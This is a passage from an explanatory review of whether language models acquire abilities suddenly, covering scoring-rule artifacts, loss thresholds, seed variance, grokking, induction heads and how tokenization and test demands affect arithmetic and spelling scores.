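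Schaeffer and colleagues also created a jump on purpose. They took image-recognition networks whose accuracy rose gradually with size and gave credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly. The networks then seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. This is convincing evidence that a scoring rule is enough to produce a jump, though other jumps could have other causes. They say their argument concerns some previously claimed emergent abilities and that language models may still have others.

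The largest model's correct sums were still correct after the re-scoring, but the re-scoring removed a reason to think that the models' outputs had changed abruptly between one size and the next.

Even on that point the GPT-3 evidence is thinner than the smooth curves suggest. Only four sizes were available to the team, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model, where the two-digit scores had risen so sharply, was missing. Brown and colleagues' published scores allow a rough check. If every three-digit sum has a three-digit answer and the errors are independent, the cube root of the score gives the accuracy on a single digit:

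| Parameters | Score on three-digit sums | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% | 0.11 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55% | 0.18 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.75% | 0.20 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.9% | 0.21 |
| 13 billion | 8.4% | 0.44 |
| 175 billion | 80.2% | 0.93 |

This curve is much gentler than the original one, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. But the implied accuracy hardly changes between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters and then doubles by 13 billion. The check relies on assumptions that are not quite true, since many of the answers have four digits and the paper acknowledges that errors are not really independent. It therefore can't show that there was a genuine step, though it does show that a curve through four widely spaced models could easily miss one.

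### Objections to the mirage argument

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

One objection to partial credit is that in arithmetic only the whole answer matters. A bill with one wrong digit is wrong, and edit distance treats an error in the first digit the same as an error in the last, although the first is much worse. Partial credit can also make a bad method look good. On four-digit sums, a method that skips carrying, the hardest part of addition, gets about 64% of the columns right but only 17% of the sums.

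The objection is right that exact match shows how useful a model is, and someone deciding whether to trust a model with sums should look at it. But exact match is a poor guide to whether the model improved suddenly.

Another objection, which Wei and colleagues had made in 2022, is that knowing about the scoring rule doesn't tell anyone when a score will rise. They had already noticed that exact match could hide gradual progress, and on six BIG-bench tasks they found that the loss improved at model sizes where the scores were still flat. But this didn't let them predict the size at which the scores would start to rise. To use the formula above, a forecaster needs c and α for the particular task, and can't get either from the loss on ordinary text.

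A forecaster could try to estimate them from small models, using tests sensitive enough to detect very rare successes. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide some support for this approach in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, which found that small models with very low scores still improve consistently at a task, in ways that ordinary tests miss. Forecasting may be harder on some tasks, though. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* reports that on some tasks, as models grow, performance on hard questions first gets worse and then better, while performance on easy questions rises, falls and then rises again. At first the two trends cancel out, so a forecaster who looked only at the average would see no change until the score suddenly climbed.

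Finally, some jumps may have nothing to do with scoring. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an information-retrieval task that a transformer, the usual design for a language model, can solve at a given level of difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. A model with fewer layers can't do the task, whatever scoring rule is used. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that all emergence is an artifact of scoring, but the task was specially constructed, so the result doesn't show that GPT-3's smaller versions had too few layers to add three-digit numbers.

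### Thresholds in loss

The most direct evidence of a threshold in ordinary language models comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on varying amounts of the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared the models' loss on this text with their scores on 12 benchmarks.

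Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. A small model trained on a lot of text could match a larger one trained on less. This suggests that size matters mainly because it helps lower the loss, and that comparing models by size alone can be misleading.

On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. A loss of 2.2 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%. Two of the four, MMLU and C-Eval, are sets of multiple-choice exam questions. The other two are GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and its Chinese translation.

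To address the argument about scoring rules, Du and colleagues re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The threshold remained with both measures. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but they pointed out that it can improve without the model getting better at the task. They concluded that researchers should define emergence by loss, calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

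These results are good evidence that not every threshold comes from all-or-nothing scoring. They are less informative about arithmetic, because the check with continuous measures covered only the multiple-choice exams. GSM8K requires an exact final answer, usually after several steps of working, and smooth improvement can look sudden when scored that way. The threshold of 2.2 is also specific to one text mixture and tokenizer, so there is no reason to expect the same value in a different family of models. Scores climbed gradually after the loss passed the threshold, so the curve bends rather than jumping from failure to mastery.

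### Why one training run can mislead

Developers usually train only one model of each size, because training large models is expensive. If they trained the same model again with a different random seed, which sets the starting values of its parameters and the order of its training examples, the result might be different. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) investigated how much results vary between seeds in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, previously titled *Distributional Scaling for Emergent Capabilities*.

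Researchers trained small transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make the task easier, they let the models write answers backwards, starting with the units, and included markers that showed which digits belonged together. They trained 200 models of each size with different seeds. They also trained 250 models of each size on a counting task, in which the model had to write out all the numbers from one given number to another.

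At many sizes, some models did well on the longer sums and others did badly, with few in between. As the models got bigger, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly when the successful group became larger than the failing one.

Average scores and single training runs can both mislead. If half the models of some size score 100% and half score 0%, their average is 50%, which makes it look as if every model has half learned the task. Training only one model per size can instead make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose that 30% of models succeed at one size and 60% at the next, so that the larger size only makes success more likely. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 42% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success (0.7 × 0.6), which looks like an ability emerging. There is also a 12% chance of seeing a success followed by a failure,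 which looks as if the larger size made the model worse.

Zhao and colleagues found that scores changed smoothly with model size for some seeds and jumped suddenly for others, although the training data and settings were the same. On the counting task, the average score fell over part of the range as they made the models wider, but only because fewer models succeeded. The successful models kept improving over that range.

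Zhao and colleagues found the same two groups when they measured the highest loss on any token in each answer, so exact match did not create them. This measure is strict, since one very badly predicted digit is enough to produce a poor result, but it changes continuously and has no cut-off that could split the models in two.

There was one genuine threshold, on the addition task. No model succeeded on the longer sums with fewer than three layers or, in the experiments that varied width instead, fewer than two attention heads per layer. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens.) Some models succeeded at this minimum size, but most did so only at a larger size, so a developer with only one run per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

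In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues used Alibaba's existing Qwen2.5 language models. They reset part of the top of a model with 500 million parameters and trained it further on a mixture that was 10% MMLU questions, repeating this with 80 seeds. One group of the resulting models scored almost zero, and the other scored at least the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The failing models had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. All the versions with 1.5 billion parameters scored around chance or better. A jump in MMLU scores may therefore partly reflect a model learning how to respond to exam questions rather than suddenly gaining knowledge.

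More recent work has found the same pattern in models trained on ordinary text. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of open models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeating sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Baherwani and colleagues attribute the difference to attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens a model draws on. Larger models learned the necessary patterns more reliably. Each test used a single prompt, which is narrow evidence of a capability, although the team reports similar results with several prompts.

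Nobody knows how much of this applies to GPT-3, because OpenAI has published only one set of scores for each size. A second 13-billion-parameter model might have scored 30% on three-digit sums, or 1%. Zhao and colleagues' results may not carry over, because their addition models were tiny and were tested on sums longer than any in their training, where results vary most between seeds. Still, the pattern means that the exact size at which GPT-3 "learned" to add may have depended partly on luck.

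In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, but the two sides are closer than they appear. Exact-match scoring exaggerates many jumps, and some abrupt differences between models remain without it.

### What a step between sizes supports

The GPT-3 results firmly support the claim that arithmetic scores can jump between model sizes. With solved examples in the prompt, the largest model got about four in five three-digit sums right, while the next largest got about one in twelve. A different scoring rule or random seed wouldn't change that fact about these two models.

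The claim that the larger model had acquired a capability is weaker. The model was certainly much better at adding small numbers, and too few of the test sums were in its training text for copying to explain this. But its score fell by more than half without solved examples, and it failed most four-digit sums. It could not add if "can add" covers sums of any length, and if the phrase covers only three-digit sums, the smaller models had some of the ability too, because they got more digits right than their scores suggest.

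The jump in scores doesn't show which method the model uses. Suppose one family of models uses column addition and makes fewer slips as it grows, while another accumulates more narrow rules. If both have the same accuracy on each digit, their exact-match scores will follow the same steep curve. Gemma-2-2b, for example, had not learned general rules for addition, according to *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*.

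Comparing one model's scores on sums of different lengths is more informative than comparing models of different sizes. GPT-3's 80.2% on three-digit sums implies an accuracy of about 93% per digit. If it had been using column addition with occasional random slips, it should have scored about 75% on four-digit sums and 70% on five-digit sums, but it scored 25.5% and 9.3%. A drop that steep is hard to reconcile with one method applied equally well to every column. It fits a collection of separate rules for familiar numbers better, although GPT-3's irregular way of splitting long numbers into tokens could also explain part of the drop.

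## Changes inside one model during training

A jump in score between two models can have many causes, but two checkpoints of a single model differ only in the training between them. The architecture and starting weights are the same, and the examples came in one known order. If the later checkpoint can do something the earlier one could not, the model acquired the skill in between, and researchers can look inside both checkpoints to find out what changed.

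A single training run shows the order of events within that run, and the score often changes at a different time from the mechanism behind it. One run isn't enough to show that another would change in the same way or at the same time.

### Grokking

The most dramatic example is grokking. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, with about 400,000 parameters, to fill in arithmetic tables. One experiment used division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. One divided by two is 49, for example, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1. They trained the network on half of the equations and tested it on the other half. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 12 comes after 11.

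The network got nearly all of its training equations right within 1,000 updates of its parameters. It had very little success on the half it was not trained on until about 100,000 updates, and needed close to a million to get nearly all of those equations right.

Because the team chose which equations to hold back, copying can't explain the late success, so the network must have found some pattern in the table. Late success did not happen with every table. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, networks only memorised their training equations in the time allowed, even when they trained on 95% of the table.

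The delay depends heavily on how the network is trained. On a table of permutations, networks trained on 25–30% of the entries took 40–50% longer to generalise for each 1% of data removed. With plenty of data, the scores on seen and unseen equations rose roughly together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) removed the delay on arithmetic tables and created one on images, language and molecules. Networks can therefore learn arithmetic without a long period of memorising followed by apparent insight.

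### How one network learned to add

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside a network that groks. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until it had been through the training pairs about 10,000 times, and then rose to nearly 100%.

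The finished network adds by rotating around a circle. For example, on a circle with 113 evenly spaced positions, about 3.19° apart, 100 is at 318.6° and 50 is at 159.3°. Adding the two angles gives 477.9°, which is one full turn plus 117.9°, the position of 37. This is the right answer because 150 − 113 = 37.

The network works with the sines and cosines of these angles, in three steps:

1. It converts each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how far round the circle each number is from the next.
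2. It combines the two numbers using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives every possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.

One circle would separate the answers poorly. With k = 1, an answer that is wrong by one scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. The network therefore uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer wrong by one would score about −2.

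Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Its performance fell to chance without the five frequencies. Keeping only those frequencies reduced its loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly harmful. This is unusually strong evidence that the network uses a general procedure, at least for the numbers from 0 to 112. Nobody can test it on larger numbers because it has no symbols for them.

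### The method came before the jump

Once the team knew the method, they could measure how much of it was present at each checkpoint. One measure, restricted loss, is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output. It falls as the circular method improves. The other, excluded loss, is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network has only memorised the pairs, because memorisation hardly uses those frequencies, and rises as the network comes to rely on the circular method.

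The two measures divide training into three phases. During the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. From 1,400 to 9,400 passes, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, which means the network was gradually switching to the circular method, even on pairs it had already memorised. Its ordinary losses on seen and unseen pairs stayed flat during this phase, so they did not show the switch.

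The jump came in the third phase, which the team calls cleanup, between 9,400 and 14,000 passes. The training method included weight decay, which constantly pushes parameters towards smaller values. The circular method needs smaller parameters than the memorised answers do, so once it worked well, weight decay removed the memorised answers. Until then, they had presumably outweighed the correct sums on unseen pairs.

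This complicates the idea that a jump in performance marks when a model acquires a capability. If a capability means getting answers right across the normal range, the network acquired it at the jump. But it had learned most of the general procedure thousands of passes earlier, and the jump came when a competing mechanism disappeared.

Weight decay may not explain every case of grokking. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or similar regularisation, but Power and colleagues' division network generalised without weight decay, though very late. The circular method is also not the only one available. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led networks to qualitatively different ways of doing modular addition.

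Nobody could have used the progress measures to predict the jump, because Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to find out which five frequencies mattered. They also say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen.

### Induction heads

Ordinary language models also learn at least one simple procedure quite suddenly, which is to continue repeated sequences. The attention heads that do this are called induction heads. If a story mentions "Anna Petrov" and "Anna" appears again later, an induction head finds the token that followed the earlier "Anna" and makes "Petrov" more likely to come next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that gives each token information about the one before it.

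*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured how much models benefit from earlier text by comparing their loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15, so the probability a model gave the correct token was typically at most 16% higher at the later position. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference rose to about 0.4, which corresponds to a probability about 49% higher, and stayed there. Models of many sizes ended up at about the same value, though models with only one layer never learned to use earlier text well.

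Induction heads formed during the same period, but Olsson and colleagues rated the timing as only medium-strength, correlational evidence that the heads were responsible. Switching the heads off provides better evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this test on trained language models that were learning in context to predict artificial sequences. With the heads off, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed at chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

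An induction head is a good example of a general procedure because it can continue a repeated sequence whatever the tokens are. But the procedure is also very basic, since a model can copy "Petrov" after "Anna" without knowing anything about Anna, or even that she is a person.

The training examples partly determine when induction heads appear. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows that in a simplified transformer, the time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length makes the head take about four times as long to appear.

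### Stages in the geometry of training

The researchers in these studies chose in advance which skills to test. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tried to find stages without doing so. They used the local learning coefficient, which measures how much freedom a network's parameters have to change without making its predictions worse. The more freedom they have, the lower the coefficient and, in this sense, the simpler the network.

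A network with two parameters, x and y, illustrates this. If its loss is x² + y², the settings with a loss below some small limit ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε. If its loss is just x², y makes no difference, and the settings below the limit form a strip whose area is proportional to √ε. Making the limit 100 times stricter shrinks the disc by a factor of 100 but the strip by a factor of only 10. The local learning coefficient is essentially the power of ε, which is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. For a real network, researchers have to estimate it by sampling parameter settings close to the current ones.

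Hoogland and colleagues tracked the coefficient while training a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They marked a stage boundary wherever the curve levelled off, which gave five stages. Then they looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure that coincided with each stage.

| Stage | Updates | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one |
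| 2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common phrases of three or four tokens and began to use word order |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that look at the previous token began to form |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model began to learn from earlier text |
| 5 | After 17,000 | The team found no significant change |

The order of the stages makes sense because word pairs are the easiest pattern to learn, and an induction head can't work until another head supplies information about previous tokens. Other training runs divided into similar stages, so the order was not just an accident of one random seed. The heads that later formed the induction mechanism began to connect with each other during the second stage, before this measurably affected the model's output or the heads' attention patterns.

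The local learning coefficient describes a model's parameters rather than what the model can do, so these stages are not yet cognitive stages. Researchers have to add a cognitive description afterwards, and they had none for the fifth stage. A later stage also isn't necessarily more advanced. Hoogland and colleagues trained a much smaller network to work out a linear rule from examples. After learning to do this, the network went through two further stages in which it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones.

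The team describes the two networks as case studies and says that transformers trained differently may develop differently. It has not shown that changes in the coefficient cause the changes in behaviour.

### Carrying before the sums come out right

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found hidden progress in networks that never saw the same example twice. Their study, *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, covered 18,544 training runs on ten tasks, including addition and multiplication of binary numbers. Grokking networks see the same examples thousands of times, so results from them leave open whether hidden progress happens only when a network has had the chance to memorise.

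On six of the tasks, the loss barely fell over a wide range of computing budgets and then dropped rapidly. The same pattern appeared within single training runs. Because loss reflects partial improvement, all-or-nothing scoring can't explain this pattern.

The team then used probes to look for the intermediate results that a person would need, such as the carry in addition. The probes could read some of the carries from the networks' internal states before the loss began to fall. To check whether the networks used this information, the team erased it and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from erasing something at random. Erasing the carry lowered accuracy by an extra 41 percentage points on 16-digit binary sums, 50 on 32-digit sums and 75 on 64-digit sums.

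Naidu and colleagues suggest that a network gains little from a correct carry until it also has the other parts of the method. This is plausible, but erasing the carry can lower accuracy by 75 points only in a network that already adds well, so the erasure shows that finished networks need the carry but not that a network was already using it during the flat period. After the loss fell, many of these intermediate results also became harder for the probes to read, perhaps because the networks had begun to store them in another form.

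A network can represent a carry internally long before it carries reliably in its answers. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) cites earlier work in which small transformers learning multiplication improved last at carrying across several digits.

### Learning from the wrong end

Children are taught to add from the units column leftwards, because each carry affects the next column. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) found in *Shattered Compositionality* that transformers can learn the columns in the opposite order. They trained a model with 10.6 million parameters on a million sums of four numbers, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. The model learned to get the thousands digit right first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. It learned in the same order even when the team had it write its answers with the units digit first, which should have made the school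 method easier.

This happens because a single input digit gives information about some digits of the answer but not others. If one of the four numbers begins with a 9, the total is likely to be larger, so the thousands digit is easy to guess roughly. But if one of the numbers ends in a 7 and the others are random, every units digit in the answer is still equally likely, so the model can't learn anything about the units from one number at a time. According to *Shattered Compositionality*, some of the lower digits become easier to learn once the model has some information about the carry into the column above.

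In one experiment, a model was trained on correct sums but given no feedback on the thousands digit. It never learned the other three digits, and its error rate on each stayed at around 90%, the rate expected from random guessing. Column addition starts with the units and doesn't require knowing the thousands digit first, so the model was probably not learning that method.

The order varies with the task and format. When the team trained models to multiply a long number by a single digit, the models learned the digits from both ends at once. In Naidu and colleagues' binary additions, which began with the lowest digit, probes could read the carries near the beginning first. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports another pattern in a transformer trained to add two numbers of up to four digits. Before the model suddenly improved, the partial solution the researchers tracked was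 the leading digit of the answer, which is just the final carry. Researchers therefore can't infer a universal sequence of stages in learning to add from any one of these studies.

A model's score on one skill can also drop while it is learning another. In *Shattered Compositionality*, models learning to tell which of two numbers was larger were soon able to compare the thousands digits. They then got temporarily worse at this while learning to answer "equal", apparently because pairs that differed in only one digit looked nearly identical.

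### The same sums learned in two ways

What a model learns about numbers can depend on what else it is learning. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) trained very small transformers on four operations with the numbers 0 to 25: maximum, minimum, median and sum modulo 26. Some models learned one operation and others several. The models wrote out intermediate steps and were tested on expressions containing groups of three numbers that had never appeared in training.

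Sums were the hardest operation to learn alone, but they became easier when the training also included other operations. A model trained only on sums needed at least twice as many parameters to succeed as one trained on a mixture.

The two kinds of model also represented numbers differently. In models trained on a mixture, the internal codes for the numbers were in numerical order, and odd numbers were separate from even ones. The team saw no such structure in models trained only on sums, and suspected that these models had memorised the addition table as if the numbers were arbitrary symbols. To test this, the team shuffled the answers in an addition table for the numbers 0 to 9, so that no numerical rule could help. The shuffled table was almost as hard for models to learn as the real one, as expected if they had been memorising both.

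This suggests memorisation, but other explanations are possible. The circular codes that Nanda and colleagues found would also look disorderly to anyone who plotted them without knowing the right frequencies. The test can't settle the question, because a model that had memorised all 676 sums of two numbers could add three numbers by looking up two sums in turn.

The team also showed that the order of training matters. It took a model too small to learn sums on their own, trained it on maximum and median, and then gradually replaced these with sums. The model began to learn sums straight away. It kept its orderly code for numbers, but it began to forget maximum and median once they had disappeared from its training, so it did not build on its earlier skills the way a child normally would.

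### A taught procedure

The models in these experiments had to find their own way of doing arithmetic, or were given at most simple intermediate steps. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) instead taught a model GASING, a complete method from Indonesian schools that works from left to right and goes back to correct earlier digits when there is a carry. They trained the 86-million-parameter model from scratch on 90,000 problems with full working in Indonesian. The problems used numbers of up to three digits, and the training set covered less than 5% of the possible problems.

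Accuracy on new problems stayed below 10% at first, rose to about 60% in the middle of training and ended above 80%. The model's written working already had the right structure before the rise. The researchers showed this by blocking its access to parts of what it had written. Its predictions got worse by a larger margin when they blocked a step that the method required than when they blocked an irrelevant one. At this point, its errors were mostly in the small calculations within the working, and one error was enough to make the answer wrong.

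A modest improvement in each small calculation can therefore produce a steep rise in the final score, as with single digits under exact match. In that case the model has become more reliable at adding single digits, though an observer who saw only the final answers might think it had just discovered the method.

During the same period, probes became better at reading the result of a small calculation from the model's internal state just before it wrote the digit. Lumbantobing and Situngkir compare this to mental arithmetic, in which people recall familiar results without working them out. On their account, the model first learned the procedure and then the number facts that made it work. That is the reverse of grokking, where memorised answers came first, but the comparison is not quite fair because this model saw the whole procedure written out tens of thousands of times, while Nanda and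 colleagues' network saw only questions and answers.

### Whether ordinary language models follow an order

Nearly all of these arithmetic models were small and learned only a few tasks. An ordinary language model learns arithmetic alongside everything else in its training text, where sums are rare and easy ones are often repeated. Replacing its memorised sums with a better method may never improve its predictions much. Nikankin and colleagues found that arithmetic develops gradually in a general language model, which suggests that grokking is a poor guide to how such models usually learn it.

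The best evidence about the order in which larger models learn skills comes from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*. They tested checkpoints from four families of language models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 simple tasks. They recorded when each model's accuracy on each task first passed a fixed level, then compared the orders across models. The average correlation between two models' orders was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. The models learned copying first, then simple changes to words and finding facts in a passage, then logic and basic general knowledge, and finally arithmetic with several steps. They usually learned tasks that combined two skills after the skills themselves.

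Many skills appeared in a similar order in models with different training data, which is closer to the psychologist's idea of a stage than anything a comparison of two GPT models could show. But the order was consistent only when Liu and colleagues recorded how soon each model reached a fixed level of accuracy, not when they recorded how soon it reached a certain fraction of its own best score on each task.

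The difference matters because when a model reaches a fixed level on a task depends on both how quickly it learns the task and how well it eventually does it. If a model progresses towards its final score at the same rate on two tasks, but ends up with 100% on one and 60% on the other, it will pass 50% on the first task when it is halfway to its final score, and on the second only when it is five-sixths of the way there. The second skill will seem to emerge later, although the model was learning both at the same time. If the same tasks are hard for most models, this effect alone could produce much of the agreement between them. The results are therefore good evidence that models share an order of difficulty, but weaker evidence that they pass through the same stages.

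## How a test can hide a skill or overstate it

A model that can add may fail an addition test because it can't identify the digits, misreads the question or has no room to write out its steps. Another model may pass because the same sums were in its training data. Either problem can create or hide a step in a series of scores.

### Numbers and words in pieces

Before a language model receives any text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. The tokenizer for GPT-2 and GPT-3 joins characters that often occur together in ordinary writing, which divides numbers very irregularly. Nostalgebraist's blog post *bpe blues +* gives examples:

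| Number | Tokens |
|---|---|
| 485 | 48, 5 |
| 495 | 4, 95 |
| 2500 | 2500 |
| 3500 | 35, 00 |
| 4500 | 4, 500 |
| 4761 | 4, 76, 1 |

Someone adding 485 and 495 in columns starts with 5 + 5. In GPT-3's input, the first 5 is its own token, but the second is part of the token 95. Before the model can add in columns, it has to learn from its training text which digits tokens like 95 stand for.

This made GPT-3's arithmetic scores hard to interpret. Nostalgebraist thought the tokens must make sums harder, but wasn't sure how much they mattered, because GPT-3 handled equally odd divisions of words very well. Other readers thought the tokens explained the whole jump in scores between model sizes. They argued that addition is easy for a model once it has learned which digits each number token contains, and predicted that much smaller models would do as well if each digit were its own token. If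 so, the jump came when models became able to read numbers, and we can infer little from it about when they became able to add.

More recent experiments partly support this. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) trained models with 117 million parameters on several kinds of problem with long numbers. A model with one digit per token got 96% of additions and 78% of multiplications exactly right. A model with digits in groups of up to three got 93% and 29%. Grouping therefore made multiplication much less accurate but hardly affected addition. Both models trained on tens of millions of practice problems, so it remains unclear how GPT-3 would have done with single digits.

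Tokenization also hides letters from a model. According to *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025), tokenizers typically split "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", so a model can't count the r's unless it has learned how each piece is spelled. In another example from the paper, a model correctly wrote out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y but still answered that there were two r's, so its mistake didn't come from not knowing the spelling.

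*The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues, 2025) examines when models learn spelling. The researchers invented a vocabulary of random words, each a single token, and trained small models on 19 tasks. Seven tasks involved whole words, such as reversing their order, and twelve involved letters, such as spelling each word backwards. The letter skills appeared suddenly and late in training, and later still when the vocabulary was larger. They attribute this to ordinary text giving a model very little information about spelling, since people seldom write about the letters in a word when any reader can see them.

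With a vocabulary of 8,192 four-letter words, a model with 10 million parameters had not learned the letter tasks after 750,000 updates, while models with 45 million and 150 million parameters needed 180,000 and 81,000 updates. Cosma and colleagues then added a small component that gave the models access to the letters inside each token, and the three models needed 77,000, 53,000 and 20,000 updates, respectively. Even the smallest model could therefore learn to spell a word backwards when it had access to the letters, although anyone comparing only the original models would have concluded that this ability emerges somewhere between 10 and 45 million parameters.

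These were artificial words and very small models. Tokens also don't explain every failure with letters. Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CharBench*, found that how a tokenizer splits a word had little to do with whether models counted its letters correctly. It mattered more for questions about a letter's position, where longer tokens were associated with more errors. *StochasTok* reports that models learn spelling better if the tokenizer splits the same text in different ways during training, which suggests that the difficulty comes partly from always seeing a word divided the same way.

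### Room for working

A scratchpad is the steps a model writes out before its answer. Akyürek and Akyürek tested a version of GPT-3 on 100 pairs of numbers of each length, with three solved sums in each prompt (*Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, 2022). In some prompts, the solved sums included a full scratchpad for column addition, with every digit and carry written down. The scratchpad didn't help when the numbers were written in their usual form.

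They then put commas between the digits, so that 134 became 1,3,4. GPT-3 failed completely without a scratchpad and did much better with one, although not as well as with ordinary numbers and no scratchpad.

If hidden digits had been GPT-3's only difficulty, the commas should have helped immediately. The collapse suggests that its usual way of adding depended on numbers being written in their familiar form. GPT-3 could still follow column addition, at least roughly, when the prompt demonstrated it. It did worse when the examples left out the carries or didn't label them, and telling it that it was "a perfect calculator" made little or no difference. Because the method came from the prompt, this success is evidence that GPT-3 could carry out a general procedure, but not that it already had one.

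Newer models can write out their own working. Kreitner and colleagues tested eight leading models from 2025 on numbers with up to 15 significant digits, using 500 problems for each task. The table shows the percentage of answers that three of these models got exactly right, first with reasoning off or at its minimum, and then with long reasoning.

| Model | Addition, minimal or none | Addition, long | Multiplication, minimal or none | Multiplication, long |
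|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6 | 98.4 | 14.2 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6 | 92.4 | 20.2 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 91.0 | 20.6 | 42.2 |

GPT-5 wrote an average of 21 tokens per multiplication with minimal reasoning and 8,749 with long reasoning. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but could not check whether the commercial ones complied, so they treat the commercial models' scores as upper limits.

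A tester raised GPT-5's score on multiplication by more than 80 percentage points by changing a setting. If the two scores had come from successive models, many people would have called the difference a new stage.

### Demands that weigh more on small models

Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. A child who knows the answer may not understand the question, or may forget part of it. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether such demands affect weaker models more. They gave 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, pairs of tests that measured the same ability with different demands. In one pair, they either asked a model which word was most likely to come next in a passage or read off the probability it assigned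 to the correct word. In another, a model either had to write the answer or only had to assign the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones.

Models generally did worse on the more demanding test, and the drop was usually larger for smaller models. The effect of size was statistically significant for three of the four abilities tested, although the Pythia family mostly didn't follow the pattern. When Hu and Frank tested ten checkpoints of one model, the less demanding tests also revealed its abilities earlier in training.

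A question's format can make a small difference in skill look like a step. Suppose a small model can solve 80% of a set of problems and a large one 90%, but the small model parses the format correctly only 30% of the time and the large one 95%. If parsing the format and solving the problem are independent, the models will score 24% and about 86%.

A less demanding test is not always more accurate, however. In one of Hu and Frank's puzzles, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. Given only these two options, the larger models strongly favoured the tempting answer, while the small ones slightly favoured the right one. But the small models gave much higher probability to other, odder answers than to either option, so they had probably not solved the puzzle.

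### When a failure counts

To pass a test, a model has to read the question, understand it, do the task and write the answer in the required form, and it can fail at any of these steps. A model that does the task perfectly but gets each of the other three steps right 80% of the time will score 51%. Success on a well-controlled test is therefore more informative than failure.

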